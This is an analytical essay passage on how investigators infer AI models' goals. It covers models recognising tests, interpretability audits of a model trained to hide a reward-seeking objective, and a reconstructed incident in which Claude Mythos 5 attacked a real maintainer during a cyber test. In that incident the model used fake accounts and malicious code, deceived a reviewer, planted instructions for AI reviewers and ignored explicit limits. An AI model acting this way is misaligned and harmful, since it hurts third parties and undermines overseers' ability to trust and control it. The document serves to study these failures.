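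If an agent ignores signs of testing, the investigator can always add a missing situation to the tests. With an evaluation-aware agent, however, added tests never reach the situations of interest if every test carries a sign that real use lacks. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava. Guardrails lined the bridge in every test but in only half of the later runs. One agent was always careful, while the other took a risky shortcut where it saw too few guardrails. The careful agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and 0.024% of later runs, while the other failed in 0.008% and 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that a model's behavior in recognizable tests does not always determine its behavior elsewhere.

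In his view, it is a mistake to treat a good test result as proof of how a model behaves everywhere. Tests can still find failures and measure how a model behaves in the conditions they cover. He does not claim that benchmarks are badly designed or that a model that behaves well is probably deceiving anyone.

The paper's other theoretical result may be more useful in practice. A model can respond to the difference between testing and real use only through the signals it receives, so the less those signals reveal, the less its behavior can differ. Suppose that tests and real tasks are equally common, and that the best possible guess based on the signals would be right only 55% of the time. Then no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in tests. This limit is reassuring about common behavior but much less so about rare and serious actions, because a model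 that does something disastrous in one real task out of a thousand, and never in a test, is well within it.

### Evaluation awareness in recent models

Developers began to report the problem prominently in 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested and told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about it. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic, soon afterward, declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and murder. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. They were all variations on three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model recognized them even when it did not say so.

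In 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (its technical report on the new model) that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, but that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives more detailed measurements. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new last step with simulated tools. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs. The rate was 2.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks, and 0.76% in the original conversations. The 0.76% figure is not directly comparable because the original conversations came from a mixture of models.

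In the same simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but unvoiced awareness still might, and detecting it would require evidence from inside the model.

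Awareness of being tested was far more common in tests designed to provoke misconduct. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, placed GPT-6 Astra in six such environments. The model voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and in 50.6% at maximum effort. It rarely misbehaved. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model voiced awareness so often and testing lasted only a few days, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

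Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated setting, and the model attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are simulated, these runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. The institute did not yet know how much this reasoning affected the model's actions. It also noted that, in real incidents, other models had wrongly concluded that they were in a simulation and then gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

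Even so, developers treat bad conduct in evaluations as evidence. According to its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low because it became more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Making tests harder to recognize

Geophysicists don't have this problem. When they set off explosions to study the rock below, the rock responds the same way whatever the explosion is for. Their measurements contain errors, but they can work out in advance how each measurement depends on the Earth's interior. With an AI system, that dependence can change when the system notices it is being measured. In the coding example, the same test measures *h* − *a* if the agent takes it for real work and *h* + *a* if the agent recognizes it as a test.

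The most obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI started from real tasks for this reason, then checked realism by showing GPT-5.6 Sol an original run and a simulated one and asking it to pick out the original. GPT-5.6 Sol mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated run for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected under perfect realism. This is encouraging, but a model inside a simulation may notice things that a judge reading the transcript does not.

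The most informative tests of a model's goal are also the hardest to make realistic. The goals of honesty and approval conflict only when a reviewer wants to be misled, and a capable model may suspect that such a reviewer is part of a test. Ordinary tasks arouse less suspicion, but a model that aims for honesty and one that aims for approval would usually write the same report.

Records of real use avoid simulation, but investigators cannot choose the tasks, and most reviewers want the truth. Investigators would learn more by searching the records for cases in which a reviewer with a release date was hoping for good news, and checking the agent's reports against the test logs. These cases show how the agent behaves under real conditions when the truth may conflict with what the reviewer hopes to hear. However, they may be rare, and the agent may still suspect that somebody will check.

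A test can also work on a model that knows it is being tested, if the model cannot infer what the testers want. Suppose the coding agent is certain it is being tested but thinks the testers are equally likely to approve of either report. Approval then adds *a*/2 to both options, so the agent's choice depends only on honesty. This would be hard to arrange for honesty, since almost any model can guess that its developers want truthful reports. It may be easier for preferences on which developers have no obvious view, or in long tasks where the behavior of interest looks like an incidental detail.

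## Can looking inside a model single out its goal?

An investigator with a copy of a model can measure what happens inside it as well as watch what it does. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which then passes through many layers of computation. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information activations carry and how the model uses it.

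Such measurements could separate the coding agent's motives without a reviewer who wants a false report. Suppose the agent's activations contain an estimate of how likely the reviewer is to approve of each report, and the investigator can set that estimate to zero during ordinary runs. A truthful report then earns *h* points instead of *h* + *a*, and a false one still earns nothing, so the frequency of truthful reports depends only on *h*. With β = 5, a purely honest agent still reports truthfully 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a purely approval-seeking agent. The matrix of measurements gains the row (1, 0, 0), which could never come from observing ordinary behavior.

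This works only if the agent has such an estimate, the investigator has found it, and the edit changes nothing else. All three are hard to establish.

### A wrong goal or a wrong map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioral tests with internal measurements in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

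The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which is evidence against a simple habit such as "move right" in CoinRun. But when a grid had two equally short paths and a key that opened nothing lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

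Behavior alone could not show whether the model made wrong moves because it had a goal other than reaching the goal square or because it represented the positions of things incorrectly. To find out, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation what occupies each square. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On the largest grids, its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two steps off.

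The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. These moves look like sensible steps toward the goal by a model with an imprecise picture of the grid. Some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves, and the probe also makes mistakes. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better (87%) than the decoded map (82.5%).

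The internal evidence therefore helped to separate errors of belief from errors of motivation, a practical version of the distinction between planner and reward. It did not show that the model uses the map. When the researchers swapped in activations from a run where the goal or the model was in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they did so at every layer at once. Swapping activations in a single layer at the positions where the probe could read the map had no effect. Information that a probe can read from an activation may play no part in the model's decision.

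### Sparse autoencoders and a hidden objective

Arghal and colleagues knew that the goal square mattered because they had put it in the prompt. An investigator who doesn't know a model's goal needs a method that can suggest candidates. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few "features". Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the network learns a large dictionary of them as it is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

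Breaking an activation into dictionary features is also an inverse problem. A dictionary usually has more features than an activation has numbers, so many combinations would reconstruct the activation equally well, and we choose one by favoring few features. Suppose an activation is (1, 1), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "the report is accurate", (0, 1) for "the reviewer will approve" and (0.71, 0.71) for "a report that goes down well". We can write the activation as the first plus the second, with a total weight of 2, or as the third alone, with a weight of 1.41. Minimizing the total weight selects the third, even if the model handles accuracy and approval separately.

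To test whether such tools help, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. That version's hidden objective is to do whatever it predicts a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, will rate highly.

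The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

An auditor has to find the motive that unites these habits. Wherever the habits apply, a model with 47 separate habits would behave the same as one that wants to please reward models. The two might differ on the other five preferences, but only an auditor who already knew the list could test this.

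In earlier experiments, Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. Agents with a sparse autoencoder could succeed if the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented study, and failed if it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the autoencoder had served mainly as an elaborate way to search its training data. In a real audit, such documents might be very rare or not exist.

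### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder also tries to reconstruct activations, but it has to pass them through ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a new activation.
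3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to recover the original activations from those descriptions.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

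A description can score well without being true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honesty" whenever the activation represented expected approval, and "approval" whenever it represented honesty. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the score would not change. The score therefore has a null space of its own, and whether the model learns the swapped or unswapped vocabulary has to depend on where training starts. Before the main training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They also used a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

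### Checking the descriptions

The researchers first checked whether the descriptions contained a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, though a consistent swap of two meanings might survive translation. The researchers also used cases where they knew what an activation should contain, such as facts about a user that the conversation implied. On five such tests, the descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

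The descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these rarer. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but we can't check claims about the model's motives in the same way.

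An intervention gives a more direct test. The researchers edited a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In one experiment, the prompt promised Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and the effect was larger than when they changed the activation randomly.

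This is close to the intervention I imagined for the coding agent, because the edit changes the reward the model expects without changing the task. But the prompt stated the reward outright, and the behavior depended on small details. The behavior also did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

In a case that bears more directly on honesty, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. From the behavior alone, we might suspect deliberate deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had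 noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how sparse-autoencoder features influence an output, confirmed that the model's earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result, but gave less direct support to the conclusion about planning.

A training run of Claude Mythos Preview looked worse. The task ruled out macros, but the model used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. A coding agent that seeks approval might well produce such a record, though here the only evidence of what the model was thinking came from the descriptions.

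### What the auditors found

For the auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the natural language autoencoder on general text that excluded the documents about the invented study. But its two halves began as copies of the secretive model, so they may have retained some knowledge of the study. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the secretive model and read descriptions of its activations. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, for example, the descriptions might refer to known biases of reward models.

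According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with this tool but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers also trained only on general text, did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

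This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor with access to only the first-stage training documents did well by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder added nothing.

An auditor won by establishing that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, but this knowledge doesn't establish the model's goal. A model could know that reward models favor chocolate and still add chocolate out of habit. Because we know how the researchers trained this model, we are inclined to conclude that it adds chocolate to get higher scores from reward models. An investigator of an ordinary model could not use knowledge of its training in the same way.

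### Suspicion that the model does not express

Natural language autoencoders can also help detect evaluation awareness, which made the behavioral tests hard to interpret. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but did not. In some runs it expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but the autoencoder's descriptions contained phrases such as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

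To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never expressed that awareness in words. Anthropic reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

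Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should. It was generally higher in evaluations than in real use. It rose when they pushed the activations toward a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed the opposite way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something like suspicion, but it is only a relative measure and can miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

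Even a relative measure could help with the coding agent. If *p* is the probability the agent assigns to being in a test, its preference for the truth is *h* + (2*p* − 1)*a*. Reducing *p* by 0.1 reduces this preference by 0.2*a*. If an investigator lowers the agent's suspicion and truthful reports become rarer, the investigator can therefore conclude that *a* is positive without knowing *p*. This conclusion could be wrong if the intervention also affected something else, such as the agent's concern for accuracy.

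### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model's internals have only one right explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for certain kinds of explanation.

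One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and then interpret what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The opposite strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, one algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 (*P*) and whether both inputs are 1 (*Q*), then answers 1 if *P* is true and *Q* is false. To test whether some neurons represent *Q*, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, where the answer is 1, but replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from a run on 1 and 1. If the neurons represent *Q*, the answer should change to 0. Interchange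 accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way, and both achieved perfect accuracy. There were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. None of these networks is a language model, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask those who think the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

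One reply they discuss is that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling the network, not unique. Another is to require more of explanations, such as accounting for the neurons they leave out or passing several different kinds of test. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out.

We can apply the same test to questions about goals as to reward functions. If the coding agent's report depends on the reviewer's expected reaction under every valid explanation, it does not matter that the explanations differ about individual neurons. If the report depends on that reaction under only some of them, the internal evidence leaves the same ambiguity as the behavior did.

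### When any algorithm fits

Information in a large model is often spread over many neurons, so researchers usually transform an activation with an "alignment map" before they look for an algorithm's variables in it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task with perfect interchange accuracy, however the network works.

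Two of the proof's assumptions show why the result holds. First, different inputs always produce different activations, so an activation identifies the input it came from. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table that gives the value the algorithm's variable should have for each input. Second, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. After a swap, the map can therefore set the network to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

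For the coding agent, one algorithm might check whether the tests failed and report the result. Another might predict which report the reviewer will approve of and write that one. Both give the same reports in the recorded situations. If we put no limit on the map, we could find both algorithms inside the agent, whatever its motives are.

Sutter and colleagues also show that a computer can learn such maps in practice. They gave language models unfinished sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that determines the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With flexible maps, this algorithm almost perfectly fitted even models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

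One way to avoid this is to allow only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations. The theorem does not apply to these maps. In a model with 410 million parameters, the fit under linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as we would hope. But this restriction means assuming that models store information linearly, and they may store some of it nonlinearly. In the grid world, a nonlinear probe identified up to 76% of squares, while a linear probe identified only 39% in the same setting. Either the model stored its map in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear probe computed part of the map itself. Arghal and colleagues favor the first explanation.

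A second safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This test can expose a map that works as a lookup table, because a lookup table fails on entries it has never seen. Researchers can also try the same method on an untrained network, and distrust the method if it finds the algorithm there too. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend judging case by case.

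Interventions alone do not single out a goal, because the explanations in both studies had already passed an intervention test. An intervention is more convincing when the investigator chooses it in advance and applies it in a new setting. For example, we could look for the coding agent's estimate of approval in ordinary conversations, then check whether changing that estimate alters what the agent tells several reviewers about failed tests.

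The theorem is about alignment maps and does not directly cover natural language autoencoders. However, the verbalizer in these autoencoders is an entire language model, so it can interpret activations very flexibly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could make its own inferences and describe something the activation does not contain. They recommend confirming its descriptions with other methods.

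### A change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that the team has shifted over the past year toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

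One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

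A monitor can be useful if it raises the alarm at the right times, even if several accounts of the model's internals would explain the alarm, but an investigation into causes has to choose between those accounts. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation drove the decision.

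## What happened when investigators tried to explain one model's conduct?

Investigators had to choose between such accounts after Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked real people during a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. There were 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

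Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst of these runs, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

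During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI could not yet say to what extent the model had believed that they were characters.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations fit the record of that run. Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that the maintainer was a simulated character. It may have used that claim as an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. It may have prioritized finishing the task over avoiding harm to other people. Or it may have misunderstood the limits of the task and thought the maintainer was a permitted target.

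A false belief and a low concern for harm can produce the same attack. Suppose a model gains *c* points for completing the task and loses *w* points for harming a real person, and it assigns probability *p* to the maintainer being simulated. It attacks if *c* is greater than its expected loss, (1 − *p*)*w*. Let *c* = 1. A model with a high concern for harm (*w* = 50) that is 99% sure the maintainer is simulated expects to lose 0.5 points, so it attacks. A model that knows the maintainer is real but has little concern for harm (*w* = 0.5) expects the same loss and also attacks. Investigators can tell the two apart by changing the evidence about whether the maintainer is real. If the first model's *p* falls to 0.1, its expected loss rises to 45 points and it stops attacking, while the second model still attacks.

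The other explanations also make predictions about changed scenarios:

| Explanation | Model learns that the maintainer is real | Model learns that the maintainer is out of scope | Someone asks about the attack directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief in a simulation | stops | stops | says the maintainer is simulated |
| Belief as an excuse | continues, perhaps with a new reason | continues, perhaps with a new reason | gives weak reasons that favor the attack |
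| Task outweighs harm | continues | continues, unless it also cares about limits | may admit that the attack would harm someone |
| Misread scope | continues, if it thinks real people are fair targets | stops | says the attack is allowed |

### Replaying the attack

When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this feature to replay the attack for AISI. They edited a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then let the model continue from the edited version. Another AI system generated realistic responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

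The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was real, such as the account being much older than the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorized target, or that the attack would have consequences for real people. The researchers ran 25 replays with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225, and allowed up to 50 turns in each replay.

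The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted both preparing and attempting a harmful action as continuing. A model with a true rate much below 89% would rarely attack in all 25, so the result rules out the sharp fall expected from a sincere mistake. It also weakens the idea that the model had misread the scope, since the summary now stated the scope correctly.

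The task-over-harm explanation fits better, but one of the clarifications also counts against it. According to that clarification, nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not help solve the challenge. A model that accepted this and cared only about finishing would have tried something else. Mythos 5 may not have accepted it. It may also have been following its earlier plan, because the edited summary still listed further steps of the attack as things to do next.

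In a final variation, the researchers added a section ordering the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the number was not zero, although they note that such orders would normally come in the instructions rather than in a summary. The explicit order reduced the number from 25 to 3, while facts about the victim had no effect, which suggests that the model treats anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. The original instructions included no order to avoid deceiving people or to leave the wider internet alone.

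So a modified version of the scope explanation survives, in which the model recognized only explicit limits rather than mistaking the limits of the task. But it did not always respect explicit limits either. In some of the original runs, AISI had mistakenly put the network that the intended solution required off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a press report on both investigations, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. Respecting the limit in those runs would have meant failing the task. The faulty instructions do not explain all of the model's conduct, however, because AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

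### What the model said when asked

The researchers also stopped at the edited summary and questioned the model instead of letting it work. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. So one copy of the model could say the attack would hurt a real person while another copy, starting from the same summary, carried it out.

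If the answers reflect what the model believed while it worked, they are strong evidence that it put completing the task ahead of avoiding harm. But asking about harm draws attention to it, and a model may never consider harm while working. Among the models that attacked in the replays, only 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

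This leaves two versions of the third explanation: the model may give little weight to harm, or it may give harm reasonable weight but fail to consider it while working on a task. The summary did mention real-world consequences, which counts somewhat against inattention, but a model can overlook a line in a long summary more easily than a question. XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, attention to harm matters most before the model commits to an attack, and the replays began after that point.

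The excuse explanation also doesn't cover the attacks without any reasoning about harm, because a model that never considers whether it is hurting someone doesn't need a reason to think that it isn't.

Other models showed the same inconsistency. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends on the wording of the question, because when the question was whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and conduct remained only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

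### Reasons that favored the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached its conclusions partly because they allowed it to continue. They collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and counted how often each appeared.

The most common argument, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another argument was circular: the exercise must have a reliable solution, and attacking the maintainer is that solution, so the designers must control the maintainer. In 12% of answers, the model cited the 2026 date in its surroundings as a sign that they were artificial,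 although the date was correct.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues also stress that every clearly invalid reason they observed supported the conclusion that let the attack go on. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that sincerely held a false belief would also defend it with bad reasons that all pointed the same way.

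For a better test of the excuse explanation, the researchers repeated the questions after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack was useful. To check whether anything it had found justified this change, the researchers had another model, Opus 5, review the results of its actions. Opus 5 judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, made no difference in 6 and supported a link in 1.

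Mythos 5's stated belief therefore moved away from the evidence, which a sincere belief based on that evidence would not do. This would happen if the belief were an excuse, but it could also happen if the model reread many steps of its own attack and inferred that somebody must have permitted it. In that case, the conclusion would come from the model's past actions rather than a wish to finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive is probably task completion, but they say this is difficult to analyze.

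They also hypothesize that such reasoning comes from training, which may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. When Anthropic looked for the source of similar reasoning in other incidents, it found examples in its training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. This evidence gives the hypothesis only limited support.

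### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI, October 23. The two groups had shared and discussed their findings, so any agreement between them is not fully independent. Both have agreed to outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic examined the main run in depth and then the eight others in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer in six of the eight, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. A false belief about one maintainer explains none of this behavior, but either a strong drive to finish the task or a habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed would explain all of it.

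In the main run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and turned to the maintainer's project only when they failed. When a reviewer objected to its code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious part back. Anthropic described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That description seems fair, since the model deceived a real person. But the deception does little to show which explanation is right, because a model playing the attacker in an exercise would deceive a simulated maintainer in the same way.

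XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Anthropic judged that the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had begun with permitted methods.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. In the case of the uploaded software, Mythos 5 also kept saying that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found weak internal evidence that some of these statements did not match the model's internal state, or expressed more confidence than the model had internally.

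These findings also make a sincere mistake a less likely explanation for the AISI incident, though they come from different events. In July, Anthropic had explained three earlier incidents by saying that its models believed their targets were part of a simulation. The findings led it to write in September that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

### A hundred other scenarios

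The maintainer's project had unusual features that might have misled a model, so AISI also tested whether the behavior occurred elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios, each with a difficult security challenge, a permitted target and a summary of many failed attempts. They measured how often a model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons models gave when they did not:

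| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

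A 60% rate across such varied scenarios is hard to attribute to the peculiarities of one project. The last column shows that when Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because it had no way to proceed, which also fits the view that it puts its task ahead of avoiding harm. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attempt an attack if one became easier.

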